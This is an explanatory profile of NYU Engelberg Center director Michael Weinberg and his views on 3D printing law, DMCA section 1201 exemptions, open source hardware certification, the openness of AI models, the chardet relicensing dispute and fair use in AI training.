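# Michael Weinberg of the NYU Engelberg Center: career and views on copyright, openness and generative AI

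## Who is Michael Weinberg, and what does the job at the Engelberg Center involve?

Michael Weinberg is a lawyer who runs the Engelberg Center on Innovation Law and Policy, a research center at New York University (NYU) School of Law. According to the Center's official biography, *Michael Weinberg*, his research focuses on open source, open access and innovation. Before joining the Center, he worked at Public Knowledge, a Washington, DC nonprofit that represents consumers in technology policy debates, and then at Shapeways, a company that prints customers' 3D designs and runs a marketplace for them. He also sits on the board of the Open Source Hardware Association (OSHWA), where he oversees the certification of hardware with open designs.

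Most of this work depends on a few legal ideas. Copyright protects original creative works, such as a story, a song or a computer program, from the moment someone writes them down or records them. It covers the expression but not the underlying idea. A patent protects an invention for a much shorter time, and the inventor must apply for it and show that the invention is new, useful and non-obvious. An open license gives the public permission to use, change and share a work, usually on conditions such as crediting the author. A copyleft license also requires anyone who shares a changed version to do so on the same terms, while a permissive license, such as MIT, requires little beyond credit and the license notice. Fair use is the US rule that allows some copying of copyrighted works without permission, for instance to criticize or teach. Patent law has no equivalent.

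### The white papers on 3D printing

A 3D printer builds an object from a digital design by laying down thin layers of plastic or another material. In November 2010, when a home model cost around $1,000, Public Knowledge published Weinberg's *It Will Be Awesome if They Don't Screw it Up*, a white paper meant to prepare people experimenting with these machines for a political fight. Weinberg wanted owners of 3D printers to organize earlier than personal computer users had. Congress had passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which he thought made it harder to use computers in new ways, before most of the public had learned what fair use was.

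The paper's main legal point is that physical objects have much less protection than the files people were used to copying. Practically every song, film or book on a computer starts out with a copyright, but copyright has long excluded functional objects, on the grounds that patent law should protect them if anything should. When an object is both useful and decorative, the law treats the two aspects separately. Weinberg's example is a doorstop with a colorful print and carved sides. Someone who reproduces the whole thing may infringe the manufacturer's copyright in the decoration, but someone who copies only the size and angle that hold the door open probably does not. Most functional objects have no patent either, so anyone may copy a very large number of everyday things.

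For objects that do have patents, the rules are harsher than in copyright. A person who comes up with the same part independently still infringes, and the law makes no exception for copying at home. But patent owners have more difficulty detecting infringement. Record companies can watch file-sharing sites for it, because downloading a pirated song already makes an infringing copy. On Weinberg's account, downloading the design of a patented hinge does not in itself infringe, so the owner has to show that someone actually printed the hinge, quite possibly in a private home. Boing Boing (2010), a widely read technology and culture blog, reprinted this passage when the paper appeared.

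Weinberg therefore expected patent owners to sue companies that host design files and printer makers for contributory infringement, which means helping others to infringe. He thought existing law gave those companies good defenses. The patent owner would have to prove that at least one infringement actually occurred and that the company knew of the patent or deliberately ignored it. Also, selling a tool with substantial lawful uses does not make a company liable.

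Because the law was so favorable to printer companies, threatened manufacturers would have reason to try to change it. Weinberg predicted that they would seek copyright for functional objects with some element of design (Congress had already created a special protection for boat hulls), limits on the right to make replacement parts, and copy controls inside the printers. Public Knowledge, announcing the paper, predicted that manufacturers would follow the record and film industries and call printers tools of piracy. When the host of the radio program On the Media asked who "they" in the paper's title were, Weinberg said members of Congress were probably the most important.

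Weinberg drew practical advice from the same analysis in two shorter papers. In *What's the Deal with Copyright and 3D Printing?*, from January 2013, he told readers to ask first whether copyright protects an object, since without a copyright nobody can infringe one. In *3 Steps for Licensing Your 3D Printed Stuff*, he applied the point to people who want to share their designs, explaining that nobody can license what they do not legally control. He wrote in a Techdirt post, *Licensing Your 3D Printed Stuff* (March 11, 2015), that the answer to "what can you license?" was almost always "everything" for digital media, but could just as easily be "nothing" for a printed object.

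### Shapeways

Weinberg joined Shapeways in 2015 as general counsel, with particular responsibility for intellectual property. In *Hello Shapeways!*, he described the job as a chance to put the white papers into practice and to avoid some of the fights that had held back earlier technologies. He cited SuperFanArt, a collaboration the company had already set up between the toy maker Hasbro and its fans, as a model for how rightsholders and the people who borrow from them might get along.

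Because Shapeways hosted its users' work, it also had to handle takedown requests, in which a rightsholder asks a host to remove an item. This meant routinely applying the white papers' distinctions, since complaints about the shape of a bracket and about a cartoon figure require different responses. Weinberg also oversaw trust and safety, which involves deciding what a platform will refuse to carry, and spent much of that time on how to tell whether a customer's file was a gun part.

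### Unlocking 3D printers

The copyright dispute that has occupied Weinberg longest came from a company that makes 3D printers and concerned the DMCA of 1998. Some 3D printers check, often through a chip, whether a cartridge of material comes from an approved source, and will not run if it doesn't. The software that performs the check is a copyrighted work. Section 1201, which the DMCA added to US copyright law, forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to such a work. An owner who bypasses the check to use cheaper plastic might therefore break copyright law without copying anything.

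Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from this ban, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. The petitioner has to show that the use is otherwise lawful and that the ban is hindering it or soon will. The Office explained in *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2018) that an exemption covers only the act of breaking the lock. The Librarian cannot lift the separate ban on selling tools for breaking locks, so an exemption is most useful to owners who can break the lock themselves.

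Public Knowledge filed the first petition for 3D printers in November 2014, while Weinberg still worked there. The organization's *What does 3D printing have to do with the DMCA?* described the aim as stopping manufacturers from using copyright law to tie owners to expensive brand-name material. The printer manufacturer Stratasys opposed the petition, and Weinberg noted that the Intellectual Property Owners Association, a trade group, did too.

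The Librarian granted the exemption in October 2015, accepting that the use was probably lawful, but excluded software on printers that make goods "for use in commerce" whose production is "subject to legal or regulatory oversight". In a post written the same day, Weinberg argued that, read strictly, this condition left no printer eligible. He reasoned that product liability law alone oversees nearly every object, and any ordinary printer can make something that falls under the condition. The wording depended on what a printer produces rather than on what the owner was doing when he broke the lock.

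Weinberg blamed Stratasys for leading the Copyright Office astray. He wrote that its objections had nothing to do with copyright and consisted of warnings about falling airplanes and deadly medical implants. That is not a fair summary of the company's written case. Stratasys (2015) did argue that manufacturers must control materials to guarantee quality, but it also addressed the tests set by the statute. It argued that the petitioners had not shown any lawful use that the ban was preventing, that buyers could already choose among many printers without locks, and that the exemption would make printers less secure as a channel for distributing proprietary designs. Weinberg's criticism of the condition itself is stronger, because the Librarian justified the condition by regulatory and safety concerns that the Copyright Office has no expertise to judge.

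In the next round he asked for the exemption to be renewed and the condition removed. Nobody opposed renewal, but Stratasys opposed removing the condition, citing aircraft parts. In a December 2017 comment, Weinberg asked why Federal Aviation Administration rules were not enough to keep such parts safe, however a manufacturer made them. The new rule, effective October 28, 2018, dropped the condition. Weinberg (2018) reported that the Office found no evidence that the condition had helped health or safety. The Office also found that the software running a printer has no market of its own that circumvention could harm, and that 3D printers were not a secure channel for distributing other works, rejecting one of Stratasys's arguments from 2015.

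The later changes to the exemption were minor. The 2018 text covered only "microchip-reliant" locks and used the word "feedstock", for which Weinberg took the blame. On October 27, 2021, the Register recommended deleting "microchip-reliant" and replacing "feedstock" with "material", and Weinberg (2021) noted that nobody had objected. The rule published in the Federal Register (2024) renewed this exemption and every other one for which someone had filed a petition. Weinberg signed the latest petition on August 23, 2026, as a private individual, not for the Center. On October 28, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Office announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing all the existing exemptions except the one for repairing medical devices. If renewed, the printer exemption would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

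It is hard to tell how much difference the exemption has made. In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Weinberg wrote that third-party materials have become widely available partly because manufacturers and users trust that they are not violating section 1201. He may be right, but Stratasys described a proliferation of new materials in March 2015, months before the first exemption, and named independent suppliers that served printers without locks. The exemption makes no difference to owners of the many home printers that never check their material.

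### Screening printers for gun parts

In February 2026 Weinberg wrote on his personal site about another proposed restriction on 3D printers. Lawmakers in New York and Washington State had introduced bills to require the machines to detect gun parts and block their printing. He took it as given that governments may regulate guns, but argued that this method would not work.

One obstacle is that gun parts can look like parts with other purposes. The switch for a gun's safety, for example, looks much like a switch for a door. Weinberg wrote that no software could reliably tell them apart, and that if such software existed, it would need more computing power than a printer has. Checking each file on a remote server instead would require a constant internet connection, which desktop printers do not need today and some workplaces cannot allow.

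The alternative is to compare each file with a list of known gun parts. The easiest way is to use hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from a file's contents. But any change to the file changes its hash, so a user could avoid a match by adding a meaningless bump to a part. Comparing the geometry directly has a similar problem, because the software would have to work out which changes affect how the part functions.

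Supporters of screening often point out that paper printers have systems that stop them from printing banknotes. Weinberg, who said he was not an expert on those systems, replied that a few companies make most paper printers and discourage tinkering. Desktop 3D printers descend from open source designs, and most run open source software, so a single software update could remove the screening for everyone who installed it. He also objected in principle, comparing the requirement to making telephone companies listen to every call to catch bank fraud.

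The technical case against the filter is convincing where people set out to evade it. It is less complete if a legislature only wants to stop people who download a well-known gun file and print it unchanged. A list of hashes could do that on a printer whose owner never alters the software. Weinberg answers that open source packages might come with the check already disabled, so even casual users would avoid it without trying. That answer is weaker the more people own closed machines. He called those machines highly hackable too, but his petitions to the Copyright Office rest on the fact that manufacturers keep putting locks on printers, and they would have little reason to do so if the locks stopped nobody.

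### The Engelberg Center

Weinberg joined the Center in 2018. He told JIPEL, an NYU law journal, that he had been looking for a place that could have more influence on debates about technology policy. He likened the Center to an embassy between the law school and everyone else. For instance, a computer scientist with a legal question about artificial intelligence can come there to think it through with lawyers, and academics can test their ideas against the experience of people who work in the field.

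The executive director's job is largely to organize those meetings and turn them into something practitioners can use. The Engelberg Center's *2025 Year in Review* (2025), which Weinberg introduced, lists events on subjects from drug patents to social media design, along with a podcast and affiliated legal clinics. Seven law professors serve as faculty co-directors and supply much of the Center's scholarship, including Barton Beebe's open-source trademark casebook and a free copyright textbook by Jeanne Fromer and Chris Sprigman. Weinberg's own publications there tend to be reports and guides. The Center lists a 2019 study in which he and Gabriel Nicholas examined whether the data users can export from Facebook would help a competitor. They concluded that it would not help very much.

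Weinberg also co-directs the GLAM-E Lab, named for galleries, libraries, archives and museums (GLAM). The Lab provides legal counsel to institutions that are opening their collections to the public, and uses that experience to write model policies and terms. In 2025, it published a survey of the AI bots that strain the websites of GLAM institutions.

*The Anti-Ownership Ebook Economy*, one of the Center's better-known reports, examines how the ebook market came to limit ownership. A person who buys a printed book can lend or resell it, while a person who pays for an ebook usually receives only a license, on terms the seller sets. Weinberg told JIPEL that publishers, writers, readers and librarians each carefully explained the pressures on them, and that the present arrangement balances those pressures. He also said that each group made assumptions about the others that were not always right.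 The report's subtitle, *How Publishers and Platforms Have Reshaped How We Read in the Digital Age*, attributes the change only to publishers and platforms.

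## How does open source hardware certification work, and what can licenses not do for hardware?

Open source hardware means physical products whose makers publish the designs, so that anyone can study, change, make and sell them. Nobody owns the phrase or controls the gear-shaped logo that the community adopted for it. When OSHWA launched its certification program in October 2016, Weinberg explained that creators were putting both on products that did not meet the community's definition, so users could not tell what the label meant. In a 2025 talk at FOSDEM, an open source conference in Brussels, he also said that some companies wanted to publish their designs but held back because they feared the community's anger if they got something wrong.

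OSHWA's *Definition* adapts an older set of rules for open source software. The maker must publish design files in the format a designer would use to change them, not just files prepared for a factory. The license must let anyone modify the design and sell products made from it without paying a royalty. It can require credit but cannot exclude any group of people or field of use, including business. If the product needs software to work, the license can also require either that the software be open source or that there be enough documentation for someone else to write it.

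### From application to logo

To certify a product, a maker puts its design files, documentation and any software online, then fills out a form, free of charge, with links to them and the license for each. By submitting the form, the maker accepts a contract with OSHWA, renewable every year, promising that the product meets the definition of open source hardware.

Few makers of electronics design their own chips, so the program requires them to open only what they control. Under the OSHWA requirements, a chip from another company can stay closed if anyone can read and share its datasheet, the document that describes how to use the chip.

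Under the program's 2015 specification, makers certified themselves and notified OSHWA by email. OSHWA still calls the process self-certification, but a review team now checks each application. The reviewers know open hardware but don't specialize in the product's own field, such as microcontroller design. If a file is missing or a license is wrong, they write back to the maker.

After approval, the maker may use the certification logo and receives an identifier. According to OSHWA's *OSHW Certification Mark Usage*, the identifier is a two-letter country code followed by a six-digit number, such as US000001. Anyone can look up the identifier in a public directory, which links to the maker's files but does not store them.

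After certification, checks come mostly from users. Someone who tries to build on a design and finds a piece missing can complain to OSHWA, which consults an expert and contacts the maker. The maker can supply the missing piece, dispute the complaint or give up the certification. If the maker does nothing, OSHWA sends a second notice after 90 days and may publish the maker's name after 120. It may charge up to $500 a month after 180 days, $1,000 after a year and $10,000 after two years, and can finally end the agreement. A maker acting in good faith can often avoid a penalty by removing the logo.

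The fines are contractual, so they apply only to makers who signed the contract. OSHWA relies on trademark law against everyone else. Trademark law protects the names and logos buyers use to identify who is responsible for a product. Weinberg (2018) announced that the logo had become a registered trademark, which meant OSHWA could sue anyone who used it on hardware that did not meet the definition. But OSHWA cannot stop them from printing the words "open source hardware" on the box.

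### The program's first ten years

Weinberg wrote in *OSHWA Certification 2.0 is Here* that OSHWA had certified over 200 products from 27 countries by September 2018. Version 2.0, which launched that month, replaced an embedded Google spreadsheet with a searchable directory. It also required makers to name separate licenses for hardware, software and documentation, because users often couldn't tell what a single label covered.

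The directory held nearly 3,000 products from 65 countries by the 2025 talk. Make:, a magazine for hobbyist builders, reported 3,326 certifications after OSHWA added 16 in May 2026. Growth has been uneven. Weinberg's yearly license counts total 957 certifications for 2020, when the electronics company Adafruit was certifying many of its products.

Weinberg's main lesson in the 2025 talk was that review by non-specialists works if users can report problems afterwards. He said complaints had improved the documentation and OSHWA revoked a certification a couple of times a year, which he took as a sign that the logo means something. But so few revocations among 3,000 products could mean that nearly everyone complies or that few people try to build from the files.

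The directory is little help in deciding between these explanations. Makers can record which earlier designs they built on, but Weinberg said the vast majority of entries have no such citations. Certification therefore does not show whether anyone has reused a design. It also does not show whether the design is good, and the contract forbids makers from using the logo to claim superior quality.

Weinberg also acknowledged that parts of the program had only partly worked. He had hoped that other institutions would rely on the certification instead of checking openness themselves. Weinberg (2021) reported that the academic journal HardwareX does so, but few others have followed. The program also built an interface that lets other software search the directory and submit applications, but hardly anyone uses it to submit them. Most makers keep their files on GitHub, a site designed for software,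 despite repeated efforts to build an equivalent for hardware. In the abstract of a later talk, *Lessons from 10+ Years of Certifying Open Source Hardware*, Weinberg (2026) puts the program's reach at almost 70 countries and presents it as a success that other communities could learn from.

### The Arduino Uno Q

Arduino makes small programmable circuit boards that are popular with hobbyists and schools. In October 2025 it announced its acquisition by the chipmaker Qualcomm and a new board, the Uno Q, which it marketed as open source. Weinberg (2025) objected that Arduino had released files for manufacturing the board but none that would let anyone modify it. The manufacturing files included Gerber files, which specify where the copper goes, and the open source hardware definition does not accept these in place of editable files. Arduino had also not released the source code of App Lab, the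 program that accompanies the board, and said only that it was working on it.

The objection to the board files may be out of date. On October 31, Arduino (2025) announced that it had published CAD (computer-aided design) files for the board a few days earlier. A user of the company's forum, rickygai, opened the board file in a free viewer for Allegro, a commercial design program, but the viewer cannot edit it (*Arduino continues to be open source*). The definition allows files in a CAD program's own format, even if the program is not free. But in the same forum discussion, an Arduino employee confirmed that the App Lab code was still unpublished.

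Weinberg's other objection was to the chips. The processor on the older Uno came from another company, so Arduino had no right to open its design. But Weinberg argued that because Qualcomm owns Arduino, Qualcomm's chips count as the maker's own contribution and would have to be open. The 2015 specification, which Weinberg posted, extends this duty to affiliated companies so that a corporation cannot set up an "open subsidiary" to sell products containing its closed technology.

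Under this rule, an independent company could buy the same Qualcomm chips, build an identical board and have it certified, provided the datasheets were public, even though a user who wanted to modify the board would be no better off with the certified version. Because certification depends on how much the maker has held back, it is a fair test of the maker's conduct but an imperfect guide to what a user can change.

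### Why licenses control less in hardware

Hardware licenses are limited because copyright excludes functional features, a rule Weinberg discusses in his 3D printing papers. Weinberg (2026) calls software "born closed", since copyright covers all of it from the start, and functional hardware "born open". Reusing code requires copying it, which requires permission, and a copyleft license attaches conditions to that permission. If no right covers a hardware part, anyone can copy it without a license and is not bound by the license's conditions.

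Hackaday (2016), a website for electronics hobbyists, gave this as the reason OSHWA created a certification instead of a hardware license. Some people have suggested extending intellectual property rights to functional parts just so makers could license them openly. Weinberg thinks this would be perverse, since those parts are already free for everyone to use.

The maker of a circuit board that measures air quality might sell it with firmware (the software that runs on the board) and a manual, and publish the design files.

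| Part | What usually protects it | What a license can control |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit and the functional layout | Nothing, unless the maker has a patent | Nothing, unless the maker has a patent |
| A picture printed on the board | Copyright | Copying the picture |
| The design files | Copyright in some cases | Perhaps copying the files, but not making the board |
| The firmware | Copyright | Copying, changing and sharing the code |
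| The manual | Copyright | Copying the text and photos, but not following the instructions |

A competitor could therefore buy the board, redraw the circuit, write new firmware and a new manual, and sell the result without publishing anything. A copyleft license on the original could not prevent this. Trademark law would stop the competitor only from using the original maker's name or logo.

OSHWA's *Hardware* guidance describes the licenses as tools for guiding good actors, not for punishing bad ones, because a clear license reassures people who would otherwise worry about being sued. Weinberg (2025) recommends three licenses from CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN-OHL-P is permissive. CERN-OHL-W requires people who modify the hardware to share their changes, and CERN-OHL-S also applies to any larger product that contains the hardware. In his example of an openly licensed eye socket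 used in a giant robot, the rest of the robot can stay closed under CERN-OHL-W but must be open under CERN-OHL-S. He warns that a creator may not always be able to enforce such a condition in court.

In a March post comparing hardware with software that AI can rewrite, Weinberg (2026) argued that open hardware works anyway, largely because people respect the licenses and disapprove of those who violate their spirit. That is plausible in a small community where makers know one another, but he gives no figures. A manufacturer outside the community also has little reason to care about its disapproval.

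Weinberg (2025) also counted the licenses that makers of certified products chose between 2016 and 2025. In the 2025 figures, CERN-OHL-S was the most common hardware license, with 52 uses. MIT was the most common license overall, with 85, but 79 of those were for software. The current versions of the three CERN licenses together accounted for 104 of the 215 hardware licenses, up from 74 of 226 in 2022. These counts are rough because the form did not offer MIT for hardware until August 2025, so makers who used it had to choose "Other", and because the license in the directory may differ from the one in the maker's files.

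### The Prusa license

Prusa Research, a Czech manufacturer of 3D printers, built its business on open designs. In December 2025 it released the CAD files for the frames of two printers under its own Open Community License. Hobbyists may use, change and share the designs. Businesses may use them internally and make spare parts for their own machines, but nobody may sell printers or modified designs based on the files without a separate agreement. The ban on selling conflicts with the open source hardware definition.

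Prusa said it had withheld files because existing licenses did not protect the people who designed them. Companies would mass-produce a community member's design without paying the designer, and sometimes without crediting them. The GPL, a copyleft software license, allows commercial copying, and Prusa complained that a company could comply with it by posting a messy, undocumented archive. The non-commercial Creative Commons license does not cover patents, and Prusa feared that a strict reading would stop a business from making a spare part for its own machine.

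Prusa also described the case of Dummy 13, a popular printable figure that its designer had shared under a Creative Commons license. Another company obtained a US design patent on the figure and demanded more than $10,000 a year from sellers. Prusa is paying to challenge the patent. It admitted that its own license would not have prevented the patent, but argued that anyone who downloads a file accepts the license, so a designer could also sue for breach of contract.

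Weinberg replied that the license treats nonexistent rights as real. As he understood it, Prusa's original complaint was that competitors copied mechanical parts of its printers. Copyright never covered those parts, so competitors had not needed the open licenses to copy them, and a stricter license would not stop them. He acknowledged that the license's text covers only actual intellectual property, but its official examples include a fan shroud and replacement parts. He worried most that people would learn to ask permission for things that are already free to use.

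He is right about a competitor who buys a printer and measures its parts, since that competitor has neither downloaded files nor agreed to any terms. His argument is less complete for a competitor who downloads the files. He concedes in a footnote that copyright may cover some CAD files, though he thinks it often does not, and he does not address the contract argument. He also dismisses patents as rarely relevant to open hardware, while Prusa says it is applying for them. A license backed by a patent could control use of the patented invention, although the inventions Prusa named are not part of the frames it released.

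Weinberg's concern about unnecessary permissions also applies to OSHWA, though less strongly. OSHWA requires a hardware license for every certified product, even when copyright protection is unlikely according to its own guidance. The license may reassure cautious users, but it also suggests that they needed a license to use the hardware.

The license also has drafting problems. In *Open Community License v1*, Mitchell (2026), a lawyer who has written public licenses, went through the text line by line. He noted that it never defines "non-commercial" and that "internal production use" is not a standard legal phrase. He would rely on the license as a hobbyist but advised everyone else to think twice.

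Prusa has since released version 1.1, which adds optional clauses and requires modified designs to stay under the same license. Prusa reported that creators had published thousands of projects under the license within five months. *License to Grill* (Mensley, 2026) reports that the company is also adding CERN-OHL-S as an option on Printables, its site for sharing designs. CERN-OHL-S already removes the need to combine different licenses for a product's hardware, software and documentation, a problem Prusa had raised, but it allows anyone to sell products made from the design.

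## Can a license show that an AI model is open, or keep software open once AI can rewrite it?

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications technology, asked for comments on AI models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves. NTIA (2024) reported receiving more than 300 comments. In a narrowly focused comment that March, Weinberg argued that, at least for now, officials could not use a model's license as a quick check that the model is open.

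Outside AI, a license is often enough to show that something is open. A research funder can require software to carry a license approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard list of open source licenses, and then only has to check the license. Weinberg wrote that this works because software is relatively discrete and its licenses are mature and widely used. It is harder for hardware, which combines parts that copyright protects to different degrees. He thought AI models resembled hardware, because people did not agree on whether an open model had to include its weights, code or training data. He therefore advised against any definition of openness that a developer could meet just by picking the right license.

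### Weights, code and training data

Code comes closest to passing Weinberg's test. The programs that train and run a model are ordinary software, and developers have long experience with licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0. But an open license on the code does not show whether the developer has released anything else.

A model's weights come as a fairly discrete set of files, but their licensing is immature. It is unsettled whether copyright protects numbers that a computer calculated in training, so a license on them may control as little as a license on a hinge. AI companies have also written their own licenses. In the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, Gabriel Toscano, a Duke University student who studied about 20,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, described several that borrow the language of open source and then add restrictions. The license for Alibaba's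 Qwen, for example, limits use in products with more than 100 million active users. The DeepSeek and Grok licenses include acceptable use policies that can change later and are often on a separate web page.

Training data fails both parts of the test. Developers train large models on works by a vast number of people, scattered across many sources, and they cannot openly license works that belong to other people. Whether they needed permission to train on those works is a separate question.

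### Attempts at a definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) approved a definition of open source AI in October 2024. OSI started by asking how to fix a faulty AI system and concluded that source code alone is not enough. According to OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*, the definition requires a developer to release the weights, the code used to train the system and the code used to build the dataset. The developer must also release the training data or, where that is impossible, describe it in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

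This supports Weinberg's view that a license on one part of a model is not enough, but the definition did not produce the consensus he was waiting for. FOSS Force (2025), a news site about free software, listed the main objections: the definition does not require open training data, the term may not suit AI at all, and stretching it could make it useless. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) replied that requiring open training data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. Mitchell (2024) objected that OSI had made its own approval part of what "open" means. OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced a series of meetings to discuss the definition's future, two years after its release.

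Others don't draw a single line between open and closed AI. In *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, from August 2026, Mozilla presents a framework for rating data, code, weights and documentation separately, and deliberately sets no correct level of openness. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, divide AI into eight components, including computing power and human labor.

Governments have used simpler tests. The NTIA's own July 2024 report recommended monitoring the risks of open weights but not yet restricting the weights. Nobel and colleagues criticize the report for concentrating almost entirely on the weights, but the president had asked the agency about the risks of making weights widely available. The license matters little to that question because a criminal who has the weights can ignore it.

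*Mike Weinberg on open licensing* (2024), a reply to Weinberg from the European think tank Open Future, said that the European Union's AI Act defines open source AI by whether it has a free and open-source license, the approach he had warned against. Open Future objected that this definition leaves out transparency about data. Its description of the Act is slightly too simple, because recital 102 also calls for developers of open general-purpose models to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The recital does not call for them to publish the training data.

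### The case for a license test

In its own comment to the NTIA, the Open Source Initiative (2024) argued that open source software had succeeded for three decades because everyone relied on one definition and one list of approved licenses. Checking a license takes seconds, and a computer can do it for thousands of models, but it takes an expert to decide whether a description of training data would let someone rebuild the model. OSHWA, whose reviewers look at the files, has certified a little over 3,000 products in ten years, while Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of models.

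Toscano found that nearly 60% of the models labeled "open" had no license, although he chose them by keyword and called the results noisy. A license check would flag all of those, as well as models with restrictions like Qwen's. Weinberg's argument shows that an open license should not be enough to pass a model, but licenses could still serve as a quick first filter if someone then checks what the developer has released.

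### The chardet dispute

In his 2024 comment, Weinberg treated software as the easy case. Two years later, a dispute over a small program raised doubts about whether licenses could keep even software open.

Chardet is a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a limited copyleft license. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained it since 2012, wanted a different license because the LGPL had kept chardet out of Python's standard library. He wrote in 2021 that he would change the license if he could but saw no way to do so (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*). In early March 2026 he released version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT license, after rewriting the library in five days with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

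Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to do this. He argued that calling the new version a complete rewrite was irrelevant, because the people behind it had "ample exposure" to the old code (Willison, 2026, *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*). In a traditional clean-room rewrite, one team studies the old program and writes a specification, and another team that has never seen the program writes new code from it. Blanchard admitted that he had not separated the roles this way, but replied that a clean room is only a way to ensure that the new code does not derive from the old, which he said he could show directly.

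Blanchard's main evidence came from JPlag, a plagiarism detector that compares the structure of code and ignores variable names. It found at most 1.29% similarity between the new version and the previous one, whereas most earlier releases had scored above 80% against their predecessors. He also reported that a search of the project's history found no surviving line by Pilgrim. The design changed too, from running dozens of detectors in parallel and comparing their confidence to narrowing down the candidates in 12 successive stages.

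The evidence on whether Claude had seen the old code is less favorable to Blanchard. Claude's training data included chardet, and when Blanchard asked the model to describe the old design from memory, it did so in detail, with some errors. He had told Pilgrim that he started with "no access to the old source tree". The log he later published shows that Claude read several old files during the rewrite, three of them because Blanchard told it to. He says he wrote nearly all of the code in those three. Without being asked, Claude also read a central file of 567 lines, 32 of which were Pilgrim's. By then it had already written the new detection engine, and the log shows no sign that it opened the old detection code while doing so.

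Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, tested how much a JPlag score can prove. They asked coding agents to rewrite six copyleft Python projects from scratch, with the original code left in the agents' workspace. Of 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% similarity, and 22 scored no higher than unrelated programs can score against each other. Three identical runs on one project gave 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%, so a person could run an agent several times and publish only the lowest score. They take no side on chardet, but conclude that 1.29% is consistent with both an independent program and a rewrite made with the original at hand. They consider records of the process better evidence, and Blanchard deserves credit for publishing his.

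Access to the old code is not enough to establish infringement, though; the new version would also have to contain protected expression from the old one. Richard Fontana, a co-author of the current LGPL, wrote that he saw no basis for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to use that license, since as far as he knew nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any such material. He added that he probably would not have chosen the MIT license himself.

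### Does copyright cover what code does?

Weinberg wrote mostly about what the dispute meant for open source, rather than its merits. He argued that copyright protects code as written, not the function it performs. An open source license therefore has force only if people need to copy the code, and AI has made it much easier to reproduce the function without copying the code.

Weinberg cites *Google v. Oracle* for this rule, but the Supreme Court did not decide the point in that case. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Java code that name and organize the language's functions. In 2021 the Court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright protected those lines, and held that copying them was fair use. The Copyright Act supports Weinberg better, because it denies protection to any idea, process, system or method of operation.

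His summary is also a little too narrow. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), an appeals court set aside elements dictated by efficiency or outside constraints, then compared the structure of the two programs as well as their text. A rewrite could therefore infringe without repeating a line if it kept enough of the original's protected structure. This is why Blanchard's account of the new design matters more than his similarity score. Corbet similarly notes that a program translated into another language would score very low, but that most people would still consider it a derived work.

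Some supporters of copyleft might want copyright to cover function, so that rewriting could no longer remove a license. Weinberg opposes this because the first person to write code for sorting numbers could then control every other program that sorts them until 70 years after their own death. Open source has also depended on the freedom to rewrite, since the GNU project began as a reimplementation of the proprietary Unix system. Techdirt's *Can Agentic AI Coding Tools Finally End Copyright For Software* notes that AI can rewrite proprietary programs too. Wider copyright would also protect the owners of those programs, who can better afford to sue.

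AI rewriting still weakens copyleft. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that AI makes copyleft easier to escape than its supporters have ever had to face. In the experiment by Moumoula and colleagues, agents typically took half an hour to write a new version and another 20 minutes to repair it. The projects were small, with fewer than 10,000 lines of code each, and the tests did not cover all of the code.

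### Would hardware norms work for software?

Weinberg proposes that software developers learn from open hardware, where licenses work largely as social signals even when courts cannot enforce them. Choksi and Grimmelmann take a similar view of software licenses in *How Licenses Learn*, calling each one "a statement of values, in legally executable form". Weinberg adds that lawsuits over open source licenses are extremely rare, so social pressure may already account for much of the compliance with them.

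But lawsuits could also be rare because the threat of one is enough to make people comply. The chardet case fits this explanation better. Blanchard disliked the LGPL for years but kept it while he believed the law gave him no choice. Once he thought a rewrite would free him from it, he changed the license. Public criticism led him to publish detailed records, but he kept the new version and later moved it to 0BSD, a license that does not even require credit.

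Social pressure also requires some agreement about what people should do, and programmers have long disagreed about copyleft. In *AI And The Ship of Theseus*, Ronacher (2026) welcomed the chardet rewrite, though he admitted he was biased because he had wanted the library under another license for years. Willison leaned toward considering the rewrite legitimate. A hardware community can see when a competitor sells a copied product, but a company can rewrite a copyleft library for its own product without telling anyone. Even in hardware, norms have limits, as Prusa's complaints about competitors show.

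Corbet thought the release would have drawn much less attention under a new name. Blanchard kept the old one so that users of chardet, which has more than 130 million downloads a month, would get the faster version automatically. Ronacher suggests that authors rely on trademarks instead of licenses, much as OSHWA does with its certification logo. A trademark might have let Pilgrim stop Blanchard from using the name, but not from publishing the code.

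## What does Weinberg say about the works used to train generative AI?

Whether Anthropic needed permission to train Claude on code like chardet's is separate from whether the rewrite infringed. Weinberg has written about such training since 2022, and he set out the alternatives most clearly in a June 2025 post about the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text for training language models. If training is fair use, he wrote, the developer needs no permission, so a work's license does not matter. If it is not, the developer must follow a license, and most open licenses require at least attribution. Weinberg believes that fair use covers most AI training in the United States and that this is also the better policy.

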